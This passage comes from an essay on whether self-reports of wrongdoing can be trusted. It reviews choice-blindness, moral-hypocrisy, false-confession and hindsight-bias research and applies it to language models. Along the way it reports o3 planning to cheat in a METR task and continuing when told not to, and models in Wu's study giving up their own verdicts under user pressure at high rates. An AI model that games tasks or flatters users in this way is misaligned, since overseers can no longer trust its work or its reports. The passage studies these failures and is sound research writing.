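A skilled interviewer may be able to help people avoid confabulating. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the face procedure, but for some choices an expert guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with the 20.4% that the paper gives for the original procedure.

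They concluded that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but can gain access to the process if we attend to it in the right way. The large jump in detection shows that the usual failure is not inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that people can access the decision process itself. To catch a swap, a person only needs to remember which face she chose, and talking about a choice at length should strengthen that memory even if she is wrong about why she made it. The expert's extra attention may also have made participants more watchful.

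### The record and the decision

These experiments show that people can give a fluent, confident explanation based on the record they are shown rather than on their original decision. They do not measure how often this happens in ordinary life, where the record is usually accurate and relying on it gives the right answer.

A language model that judges its own conduct usually has a record of it too, in the transcript in its context. When METR asked o3 about its plan to cheat, nobody had swapped the plan, so o3 was not mistaken about what it was judging. But METR did not vary the record while keeping the original act fixed, as Johansson and colleagues did to tell whether an explanation was based on the act or the record. Later versions of this test on AI include Wu's 2026 study of human annotators and models, and an experiment that placed a prefilled word in a model's turn.

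The comparison is also limited because people in choice-blindness experiments defend the choice they are shown, explaining why the face is attractive or why the policy is right. A model that condemns an action the transcript presents as its own is doing the opposite, and a tendency to justify whatever one seems to have done would make such condemnation less likely.

The nearest human case is *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), in which people rejected choices they had really made. Eighty participants saw two faces on a screen. Card backs then covered both faces, and participants moved a cursor to the one they preferred. On some trials, the computer forced the cursor to the wrong card, but the face that then appeared was still the one the participant wanted. Participants pressed a button to say they preferred the other face in 59% of these trials, compared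 with 1.6% when the computer did not interfere.

They were also very confident, averaging about 6.4 out of 7. When they later saw the same pairs again, they were less likely to choose the face they had originally preferred. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on a simple rule that if the cursor went to the wrong place, the choice couldn't be theirs. This rule normally gives the right answer, but here it led people to deny making a choice that matched what they had wanted.

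So people can be confidently wrong about their choices, accepting one they did not make or rejecting one they did, depending on the cues they see. Rejecting a choice they did make is closer to what happens when a model disavows its own action. But these participants were rejecting a face they took to be the result of a slip, not admitting that they had done anything wrong.

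## Do people who break their own moral standards recognise it?

To study whether people admit wrongdoing, psychologists need participants who have just broken a moral standard they accept. In the 1990s Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, found a simple way to create this situation. He and his colleagues let people choose between a good task and a bad one, told them a stranger would get the other, and afterward asked how moral the choice had been.

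### Batson's coin

Participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task was easy and could earn a raffle ticket for a chance at $30, while the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone, behind a closed door. The experimenters told them that they would never meet the other person and that this person would not know anyone had made a choice.

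In the first study in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), the experimenters did not mention morality before the choice. Sixteen of 20 participants took the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that those who took the better task rated the morality of their choice at 4.4 on average on a scale of 1 to 9, while those who took the dull task rated theirs at 8.4.

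Morality came up only when the experimenters asked about it, so the low ratings don't show whether most of these people knew they were being unfair when they chose. A participant who had considered fairness and ignored it would give a low rating, and so would one who had taken the better task without thinking about the stranger and saw the problem when asked. o3's "no" to METR is ambiguous in the same way.

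In the second study, before participants chose, the experimenters told them that others had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the better task, and supplied a coin. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. Honest flips would have given the better task to five of them on average, and to nine or more only about 1% of the time. The people who didn't flip took the better task just as often. But among those who took it, the flippers rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on average, and the others at 3.56.

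Some of the people who flipped the coin had really won, and their clear consciences might have raised the group's average self-rating. To test this, Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy* (2002), labeled the sides of the coin to show who would get the better task, and secretly watched participants through a small opening in the paper that covered a window. People who flipped the coin and cheated still rated themselves higher (5.56) than people who took the better task without flipping (3.89).

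When the coin is labeled, people who lose the toss can see that the better task should go to someone else. Those who took it anyway were the most likely in these experiments to know they were breaking their own standard, yet they judged themselves less harshly than people who had never used the coin. How harshly people judge an act afterward is therefore a poor measure of how clearly they recognized it as a breach.

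### The mirror

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two ways people could appear moral to themselves while acting unfairly. They could misperceive their actions as moral, or avoid comparing them with their standards. Labeling the coin that participants could flip to assign tasks made the result harder to misread, but people cheated as much as before.

To test whether people were avoiding comparing their behavior with their standards, the researchers put a mirror in the room. Experiments in the 1970s had found that people cheat less when they are more self-aware, supposedly because they notice when they fall short of their standards. With the mirror, the bias disappeared among people who flipped the coin. They took the better task half of the time and rated the morality of their decision at 8.80. Among those who did not flip, 62% took the better task.

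So people could apply the standard when something prompted them to. If the participants without a mirror had avoided comparing their behaviour with the standard, they knew the rule and knew what they were doing, but had not put the two together. They would not have already recognised that they were breaking the rule, though they would hardly have been ignorant of it either. It is also hard to see how someone could keep avoiding the comparison without at least suspecting the result.

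The mirror may have worked simply by making people feel watched. Sie notes that researchers have also changed people's moral behavior by showing them eyes. Someone who feels watched may follow a coin flip that he would otherwise have knowingly ignored. The groups in these experiments were also often small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Sie also questions whether taking the better task is wrong. Suppose two people are helping a stranger pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet at the same moment. They have an equal claim to it, and flipping a coin seems natural. If one of them arrives later, the other doesn't owe him a coin flip. Sie thinks a participant who gets to divide the tasks may be more like the person who arrived first. By talking about fairness, the experimenters imply that the two participants have an equal claim, and this alone could lower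 participants' opinion of what they did.

### Hypocrisy or a failed good intention

Batson used the term moral hypocrisy for wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), he and Elizabeth Thompson contrasted it with overpowered integrity, in which a person sincerely intends to be moral but gives up when the sacrifice becomes clear. A hypocrite flips the coin with no intention of accepting a loss, while a person with overpowered integrity intends to accept it but can't face the dull task after losing. In both cases, an observer would see the person lose the flip and take the better task anyway.

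Batson and Thompson found evidence of both motives. In one variation of the experiment, the worse task carried a threat of electric shocks. Only 30% of participants flipped the coin, and all of them took the better task. Someone who only wanted to look fair could have flipped the coin and ignored the result without risking a shock, so the drop in flipping suggests that many people gave up on both being fair and looking fair to avoid the shocks.

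Researchers can partly separate the two motives by checking whether people will commit before they know the result. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Lonnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) had participants divide money. People were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide only if they could fudge the result. Someone who sincerely meant to be fair would have no reason to refuse a coin they could not fudge. In a game of this kind, 26 of 64 people chose to flip a coin, and all 26 got the outcome that favored them. If they had all flipped honestly, the chance of this would be about 1 in 67 million.

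This suggests that many coin flippers are knowingly putting on a show. But in Batson's experiments nobody was supposed to be watching. May (2017), in *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue*, argues that people fiddle with the coin instead of just taking the better task because they care about being able to justify what they do, at least to themselves. He cites experiments by Dan Ariely in which people could lie about how many of 20 math problems they had solved. They claimed to have solved about six, while people who had no chance to lie reported four. May argues that people cheat only a little because they couldn't justify cheating more.

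Alternatively, participants may not have fully believed the promise of privacy, particularly with an experimenter waiting to question them. Each explanation could be true of some participants.

May also argues that people often rationalize before they act. If so, a person's judgment can change twice. He first thinks that taking the better task would be unfair, then persuades himself that he deserves it and takes it, and later thinks again that it was unfair. If he then says "I knew it was wrong", that is true of the time before he persuaded himself, but not of when he acted.

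### Leniency toward oneself

Psychologists also use "moral hypocrisy" to mean judging oneself more leniently than others for the same act. *Working to Ignore Our Vice* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes an experiment on this by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno. Participants could take a short, easy survey and leave the next person with a tedious set of math and mental rotation problems, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. The instructions mentioned that some people consider random assignment the fairest method, but 93% gave themselves the easy task.

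Participants who had taken the easy task then rated how fairly they had acted, on a 7-point scale. Others watched someone else take the easy task and rated that person's fairness. People rated the choice as fairer when they had made it themselves. But some participants had to remember a string of seven digits while giving their ratings, a demand psychologists call cognitive load. Under load, people rated their own choice as just as unfair as someone else's.

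Remembering digits leaves people less mental capacity for reasoning. Schwitzgebel explains that if people automatically saw their own actions as acceptable, a memory task should not make them judge themselves more harshly. If they instead first react to their own act as they would to anyone's, and then have to work to excuse it, the task should interfere with the excuse and leave the first reaction. The result fits the second model. DeSteno concluded that people have "a basic negative response" to unfairness, including their own, according to News@Northeastern's *Moral Hypocrisy is Deliberative, Finds Northeastern University Researcher* (2008).

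If this is right, people who defend themselves may have condemned themselves first, if only briefly. But the load came during the rating, not the choice, so the experiment shows at most how people first react when asked whether they acted fairly. They may have had the same reaction while choosing, or the question may have caused it.

The gap may also have disappeared for other reasons. The instructions had just told participants which method some people consider fairest, and someone busy remembering seven digits may have fallen back on that when rating herself. People also know more about their own circumstances than an observer does. A participant might have taken the easy task because she was exhausted, and the digits could have kept her from considering that real excuse rather than from inventing one. A more lenient rating would then involve neither dishonesty nor self-deception. Rai and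 Holyoak (2011) say people usually assume one or the other when they call someone a hypocrite.

The sample was also small. Begley's *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* reports 94 participants, which leaves fewer than 25 per group if the experimenters divided them evenly. With groups that small, the experiment could easily miss a real gap.

### Later tests

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, tested the effect of cognitive load again. They asked 150 students in China to judge moral offenses in short stories where the offender was either the student or somebody else. Students in the control group rated their own offenses about 0.5 points more acceptable than other people's. Among students who had to remember a complicated string of seven characters, the difference was 0.03 points.

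So far, these results support Valdesolo and DeSteno. But a third group first did a tiring exercise, identifying the color of a printed word while ignoring its meaning. Sun and colleagues expected this, like the memory task, to make careful reasoning harder, yet these students were more lenient toward themselves than the control group, with a gap of about 1.0. In a second study, load again removed the gap among students who had looked at neutral pictures, but widened it from about 1.0 to 1.2 among those who had looked at disturbing ones.

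If leniency always depended on having enough mental capacity to make excuses, tired students should have been less lenient, and load should have reduced leniency whatever pictures people had seen. Sun and colleagues suggest that fatigue weakens self-control, whereas load leaves no room for rationalizing. They may be right, but then we cannot infer what people think before they start reasoning from the missing gap under load alone. The students had also only imagined committing the acts in the stories, so they had less to excuse than someone who had just left a stranger with the hard task.

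Studies do not always find that people judge themselves more leniently than others. In a 2007 experiment, Valdesolo and DeSteno sorted 76 people into groups with meaningless labels, and found that participants forgave a selfish task assignment more readily when a member of their own group had made it than when an outsider had. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment with 610 people and did not reproduce the original findings. With people who volunteered for the hard task excluded, participants generally judged outsiders to have acted as fairly as themselves, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans judged members of the other party more harshly than members of their own.

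This study repeated the experiment on groups, not the one on load, so it does not refute DeSteno's conclusion. But it suggests that people's leniency toward themselves depends on the situation and on whom they are compared with. Researchers have since looked for the same leniency in language models.

### Four explanations of a breach

Suppose a participant takes the better task and later says, "That wasn't fair." At least four explanations are possible.

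She may not have known the standard, or it may not have occurred to her that it applied. In either case, she did not recognise beforehand that she would be breaking it.

She may have shown weakness of will, meaning that she judged the act unfair while doing it but wanted the raffle ticket more. Weakness of will by definition involves recognising the wrong beforehand. Overpowered integrity often takes this form. But if May is right that people rationalize before acting, some who seem weak-willed had stopped judging the act wrong by the time they did it.

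A person who deceives herself accepts the standard but keeps herself from seeing that she is breaking it, perhaps by not comparing her conduct with it. Whether this counts as prior recognition depends on how the self-deception works. She recognises the breach at least briefly if she notices it and then pushes the thought away, but not if she never makes the comparison.

Or she may have flipped the coin only to look fair. She would have to know what fairness requires to imitate it, so she would recognize that she was falling short of what others expect, though she might not agree that this is wrong. Likewise, a model could have prior recognition without caring about the user's intention.

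Her later verdict fits all four explanations. If she had been ignorant, the question could have alerted her to the problem. If she had been weak-willed, she would be repeating what she thought at the time. If she had deceived herself, the question, like the mirror, could have made her compare her act with her standards. And if she had been pretending, she might still be, since admitting a fault can also make a good impression.

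If she had said "That was fair", that wouldn't have shown whether she knew at the time that it was unfair either. She might still not see the problem, or she might have known exactly what she was doing and found an excuse since then. Even "I knew it was unfair" wouldn't settle the question, because people can sincerely misremember what they used to think, and some confess to things they never did.

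Researchers learn more by changing the situation before the act. If people were unfair mainly because they did not know the standard, telling them about it in advance should have made them fairer. But 80% still took the better task in Batson's first study, and 90% did in his second. METR ran a similar test when it told o3 not to cheat, which hardly changed the model's behaviour. The coin whose result people could not fudge tested for pretence, and the mirror was meant to test for self-deception.

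These comparisons show which explanations are common in a group, but not which one is true of a particular person. To learn that, Batson's team had to watch individuals as they chose. They could see through the opening in the window when someone lost the flip and took the better task anyway. This is good evidence against ignorance, though it doesn't show whether the person admitted to herself what she was doing.

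## Can people come to believe wrongly that they did wrong, or knew it?

Batson's participants had taken the better task, so the only doubt was what they had thought of doing so. People can also accept blame for something they never did. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) got students to do this in a laboratory by falsely accusing them of damaging a computer.

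### The forbidden key

The students thought they were taking a reaction-time test, which ran at a fast pace for some and a slow pace for others. The experimenters warned them not to press the Alt key because it would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, as the experimenters had arranged, and they accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent and at first denied it. Then another person in the room, who secretly worked for the experimenters, said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had not.

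Overall, 69% signed a confession, 28% came to believe they were guilty, and 9% made up details that supported the belief, according to *Individual Differences and False Confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003). *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94% signed when the witness claimed to have seen the key press, compared with 48% when she did not. The students who had both the fast test and the false witness all signed, and 65% of them told another person that they had done it, according to *Innocent but Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2009).

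A student who signs to get out of an awkward conversation still knows he is innocent, and more than half of those who signed apparently never believed the accusation. Those who did believe it are closer to a sincere self-condemnation. Their mistake was understandable, because nobody typing fast remembers every keystroke and the witness had no obvious reason to lie.

### Beyond an accidental keystroke

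People can easily press a wrong key without noticing, and confessing to it carried no penalty. Later experiments changed both conditions. Kassin and colleagues report that false evidence still produced confessions when signing would cost the participant money. In *False confessions in the lab*, Horselenberg and colleagues accused students of exam fraud, and some falsely confessed. With only 12 participants, that study shows that such confessions happen but is far too small to show how often.

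Nash and Wade edited video footage so that participants in a gambling task appeared to take money from the bank when they had lost a round. Everyone confessed, and most believed they had done it. But taking the money could have been an accident. Russano and colleagues (2005) studied a deliberate act, in which some participants broke the rules by helping another person with a problem. The experimenters accused both those who had helped and those who had not. When the accuser played down the offense, more of the guilty confessed, but false confessions rose even more. People who never helped anyone presumably remember that, so most of those who confessed falsely were probably trying to get out of the situation and didn't believe they had helped.

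*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 laboratory studies, mostly of American college students. Accusatory questioning, which includes presenting false evidence and refusing to accept denials, roughly tripled the odds of a false confession compared with simply asking. If 20% of innocent people would confess when simply asked, tripling the odds would raise that to about 43%. Catlin and colleagues warn that the true effect could be smaller because researchers may have left weaker results unpublished.

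Police cases show that people can come to believe they committed a serious crime, which laboratory studies cannot show. In 1973 Peter Reilly, who was 18, found his mother beaten to death. Detectives questioned him for hours and told him he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. He began to doubt himself, then said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and later described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. A court convicted him, but evidence later cleared him. In a Nebraska murder case, DNA exonerated six people after 20 years, and two of them still had vivid "memories" of the crime.

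A person who says "It really looks like I did it" is reasoning from evidence. Reilly concluded that he was guilty before he had any memory of the act, and the memory then looked like independent support for that conclusion. Kassin and colleagues call a confession like his an internalized false confession, as opposed to a compliant one, in which the person knows he is innocent. Nobody knows how common either kind is. The National Registry of Exonerations, which has collected more than 3,600 American cases, reports that 13% of the wrongly convicted people had confessed, but many of them never believed they were guilty.

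Listeners are poor at spotting false confessions. In one experiment that Catlin and colleagues describe, prisoners recorded a true confession to their own crime and a false one to a crime the experimenters had made up. Police officers were no more accurate than students at judging which confessions were true, but they were more confident. Details in a confession do not prove that it is true, because the suspect may have learned them from the people questioning him.

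### Knowing it all along

A person can be right about what she did but wrong about what she knew at the time. People who learn how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event.

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and the British struggled in the mountains. The students estimated the chances of a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of 20 was not told the result. Four other groups of 20 each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so three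 groups received a false report.

Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. The average estimate for the Gurkhas was 21.3% among students who didn't know the result and 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other events and other students, and in all 24 comparisons the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

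This may be reasonable. If the Gurkhas won, their position may have been stronger than it sounded, and a sensible reader should take that into account. So Fischhoff gave 80 new students the outcomes and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher, on average, than uninformed students had. The effect nearly vanished for the British victory, where the averages were 29.8% and 29.4%. Fischhoff attributed this exception to chance.

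The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One detail in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, a person looking back at a mistake may see a warning sign as obvious when it was one detail among many at the time.

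A related study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, participants estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

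Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, reproduced the "as if you had not known" experiment with 890 people, with a moderate average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. But an entry in FORRT's replication database, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. These failures are a reason not to rely too closely on the original percentages, but they cast less doubt on hindsight bias in general, which Roese and Vohs say had appeared in more than 800 papers by 2012.

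The larger difficulty is that Fischhoff asked people how likely an event was, and "I knew it was wrong" is not usually a forecast. It does depend on one when an act is wrong because of the harm it risks. A builder who skips an inspection may say after the balcony collapses that he knew it was dangerous, when he had only a vague worry. But hindsight bias gives little reason to doubt that a student who copies exam answers knew it was wrong, because whether copying breaks the rules does not depend on how things turn out.

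Hindsight bias can flatter people by letting them feel they saw something coming, but it can also make them blame themselves, so a harsh self-judgment is not necessarily more accurate than a flattering one. In the experiments in *Hindsight Bias in Depression*, people imagined everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more symptoms of depression judged the bad endings, but not the good ones, to have been more foreseeable, and misremembered what they had expected.

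### Old opinions and one's own behavior

In Goethals and Reckman's 1973 experiment, high school students misremembered whether they had thought a policy was right. Their mistake is closer to wrongly believing "I knew it was wrong" than the mistakes people make when estimating probabilities are. But the students had given their original opinions at least a week earlier, so a person is less likely to make the same mistake about something he did minutes ago.

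The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory could explain how people make such mistakes without noticing. It holds that people learn their own attitudes and feelings partly by observing their behavior and its circumstances. Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory* quotes his 1972 statement that when internal cues are weak or ambiguous, a person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". A woman who is not sure whether she enjoys opera may conclude that she does because she keeps buying tickets. Wood (1982), in *The Retrieval of Attitude Relevant Information from Memory*, suggests that the influence of such an inferred attitude depends on how easily the person can retrieve the original attitude and the information behind it.

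Bem's theory applies when internal cues are weak, as when a person gave little thought to whether she was cheating. It does not imply that someone who clearly thought "this is cheating" a moment ago must infer this from her behavior.

Self-perception theory doesn't straightforwardly predict self-condemnation. If people infer their attitudes from their conduct, someone who has just cheated should conclude that he doesn't mind cheating much. The rival theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them, so it also predicts that he will become more lenient. Greenwald (1975) thought that experiments could not decide between the two theories. Since both predict leniency, self-condemnation is somewhat more surprising and so more informative. But a person might also infer his guilt from having apologized or signed a confession.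 Kassin and Kiechel's experiment cannot show whether signing had this effect, because the accusation and the witness could have produced the belief without it.

### Why people trust admissions

People usually take an admission more seriously than a denial. This is reasonable, because guilty people have a motive to deny what they did and innocent people normally gain nothing by confessing.

American courts rely on the same idea. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. The Supreme Court explained in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) that such statements usually lack the safeguards of testimony, such as an oath and cross-examination. But a federal rule admits a statement by someone unavailable to testify if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The Third Circuit (1981),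 a federal appeals court, said the rule assumes that people do not say damaging things about themselves unless the things are true. It added that judges often need to examine the circumstances closely.

The UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest* lists two requirements for using a statement as evidence when it exposes the speaker to criminal charges. The speaker must have understood that it could incriminate him, and other circumstances must support the statement. The version of the rule in Open Casebook's *Statements Against Interest* also covers statements that would expose the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace", so the harm to the speaker need not be legal.

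The rule concerns whether the speaker *believed* the statement. A person who harms himself by speaking is probably not lying, but he can be mistaken, and the harm doesn't make his memory more accurate. Peter Reilly had strong reasons not to say that he killed his mother, but he said it because he had come to think it was true.

### When admissions are cheap

The argument that people would not falsely confess against their own interest also fails when denial is, or seems, worse for them than confession. During the Salem witch trials of 1692, 55 people confessed to witchcraft, and the authorities executed 19 people who had not confessed. Modern suspects have confessed so that they could sleep, make a phone call or go home. American investigators estimate that a typical interrogation lasts about 1.6 hours, but the average was 16.3 hours in a set of proven false confessions where the length of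 questioning was known.

People may also confess because they think the truth will protect them later. In one version of the computer experiment, innocent students were more likely to confess after hearing that the computer had recorded their keystrokes, apparently because they expected the recording to clear them. Others confess to protect someone else. In a survey of young people in detention, 17% said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those gave this reason.

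Pressure and rewards mostly produce confessions that the suspect knows are false and may stop making once he is safe. Suggestion, such as false evidence, can change what he believes, so that he repeats the confession even when nobody is pressing him. The two often occur together. American courts exclude confessions they consider involuntary, but they seldom find that psychological pressure made a confession involuntary, and the Supreme Court has allowed police to lie to suspects about the evidence since 1969.

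Anyone reading an admission should therefore ask what the speaker stood to lose by making it and what he had just heard. It is hard to identify anything a language model stands to lose by admitting fault, and training may even have rewarded it for doing so.

### What a self-condemnation can get wrong

"I deleted the file, it was wrong, and I knew it at the time" contains three claims, and each can be false while the others are true. The speaker may not have deleted the file, like the students who never touched the Alt key. She may have been entitled to delete it, and now blame herself because someone later needed it. Or she may have been wrong to delete it but not realized it at the time, and now mistake her present judgment for a memory.

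The experiments give stronger evidence that people can be wrong about whether they did something than about whether they knew it was wrong. The evidence about the act is direct, because the experimenters knew who had pressed the key. The evidence about earlier knowledge is indirect, because it comes from predictions and political opinions. None of these researchers recorded what people thought of an act just before they did it, then accused them and asked whether they had known it was wrong. Memory is probably unreliable in that case too, but how often it fails is unknown.

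Outsiders also cannot check the three claims equally well. A computer log can show who deleted the file, and the owner's instructions can show whether that was allowed, but neither shows what the person was thinking.

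## Do language models invent reasons and defend choices they did not make?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran choice-blindness experiments on both people and language models, using pairs of chatbot responses instead of faces.

### People comparing AI responses

Companies train chatbots partly by paying people to pick the better of two responses to the same message, then training the chatbot to favor responses like the ones picked. Wu recruited 50 people online to each compare 20 such pairs. After half of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen response alone on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, Wu instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

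Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Wu then had language models sort the justifications by which response they matched, and checked the results by hand. In 42 cases (21%), the justification matched the response shown after the swap. For example, one participant had chosen a response saying that Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link with the planet Venus. The page then showed a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Another 71 justifications (35.5%) were too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it". The remaining 69 (34.5%) matched the response the participant had chosen.

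Wu takes those 69 as a sign that people remembered their original choice without realizing anything was wrong. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who remembers why she picked a response can type the reason without rereading the page. She would miss the swap, but her reason could be true. The 91% figure therefore shows how rarely people object, not how often they confabulate. The 21% are the clear cases of reasons that could not have produced the choice.

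Participants' choices agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance agreement would be about 50%. Some participants were probably not reading closely, though many of the responses may also have been about equally good. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick when Wu asked about it afterward, so, as in the face experiment, some people noticed a swap without saying so at the time.

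### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu gave 200 pairs of responses to each of 15 models from eight companies. For each pair, the model picked one response and explained why. The user's next message calmly misstated the choice. If the model had picked Response B, the user wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with the misstatement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

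In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 picked Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user then said that it had preferred A, the model praised A as focused and clear, and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent. Its answer sounds much like a person defending a face she rejected, except that the model's original verdict was still in its context. This was the only such case among the pilot's 100 pairs.

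Most of the models did far better than the human annotators, but they had an easier task. The models' choices and reasons were in the transcript, while the annotators saw one response and no record that they had picked the other. Annotators with access to their own notes would presumably have caught more of the swaps.

Wu therefore ran the test again with the models' reasoning removed, so that the first turn contained only a label such as "B". DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. Three other models became significantly worse, one improved, and six stayed near perfect. Wu summarizes the result as blindness surging to over 50% when the reasoning is removed, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of most of the 15 models.

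DeepSeek-R1's result is odd because the label was still in the previous message, where the model could have found its choice. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the user's statement with their own earlier wording, while others recheck the two responses.

### Giving in to pressure

In another condition, the user stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Thirteen models provided usable data, and they gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Models that corrected nearly every false statement about their choice abandoned that choice when the user disagreed with it. AI researchers call this sycophancy.

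Giving in differs from choice blindness, in which a model misses a swap and accepts a false claim about what it chose. A model that gives in only changes its verdict on which response is better. It may still be right about what it chose, because the user has just told it. The difference is similar to that between people who confess under pressure while knowing they are innocent and people who come to believe they are guilty.

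Some of the switching could be reasonable, since another opinion should count for something when two responses are about equally good. But a model that switches nine times out of ten is hardly evaluating each case on its merits.

A model might go along with "Great, so you preferred Response A" because it has lost track of its choice or because it avoids contradicting users, and the transcript can look the same either way. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised the same doubt about people in the face experiment. Politeness was evidently not strong enough to stop the nine models that almost always corrected the user. Wu's experiment cannot show which explanation applies to the other six.

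An admission of wrongdoing that follows an accusation is open to the same doubt. A model that answers "yes" to "You cheated, didn't you?" may be giving in. o3's answers to METR are less open to this doubt because METR asked a neutral question.

Wu tested mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

### Re-reading and remembering

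To catch a swapped photograph, a person has to remember something about the face she chose, because it is no longer in view. A model that says "No, I chose B" may only be reading its earlier answer in the transcript, and a stranger with the same transcript could correct the user just as well.

A model could also identify its earlier choice correctly by comparing the responses again and inferring that it must have picked the one it now prefers. This explanation fits Wu's finding that models accepted a false statement more often when their original choice had gone against the dataset's human preferences. In those cases, a second comparison would more often favor the response the user had named.

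A model's being right about its earlier choice does not show that it has access to anything except the text of the conversation. Researchers can test how much that text matters by deleting the earlier answer. They can't do this with people, who remember their answers without being shown them again.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran such a test on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some conditions they also gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. GPT-4o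 and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

People, too, tend to favor an option more once they have chosen it, a tendency called choice-supportive bias. To test whether Gemma would stick to any answer it saw, the researchers told it that the visible answer came from another model. The effect disappeared: Gemma changed answers in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. In a very easy task, deciding which of two numbers was even, the researchers put the wrong answer in Gemma's turn. Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time, which shows that it was not just copying its earlier answer.

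Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice. A model that keeps its answer when nobody objects can therefore still abandon it too readily when somebody does, so a self-report that stays the same across repeated neutral questions may change at the first objection.

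An answer can influence a model this way even if the model did not produce it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or "no" as the model's own reply to one question, then asked a different question about the same thing. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might be followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" In 22 models, the inserted word shifted the second answer. Armstrong traced the effect to one direction in each model's internal activity, a pattern of change that was similar across topics. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model.

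In the main version of the experiment, the instructions told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. The model could reasonably treat the first answer as a clue about which sort of adult it was playing, so some of the shift may be sensible inference rather than a tendency to stick to an earlier answer. Either way, the shift depended on the answer in the record. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), explanations also followed whichever choice had entered the model's context.

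Models do not always accept answers falsely attributed to them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recognized that an inserted answer was not its own, and at other times returned to its usual preference without mentioning the insertion.

### Stated reasons and measured ones

Wu's experiment can show that a model has defended a choice it did not make, but not whether its reasons for its real choices are accurate. To check those reasons, researchers need an independent estimate of what influenced the choices.

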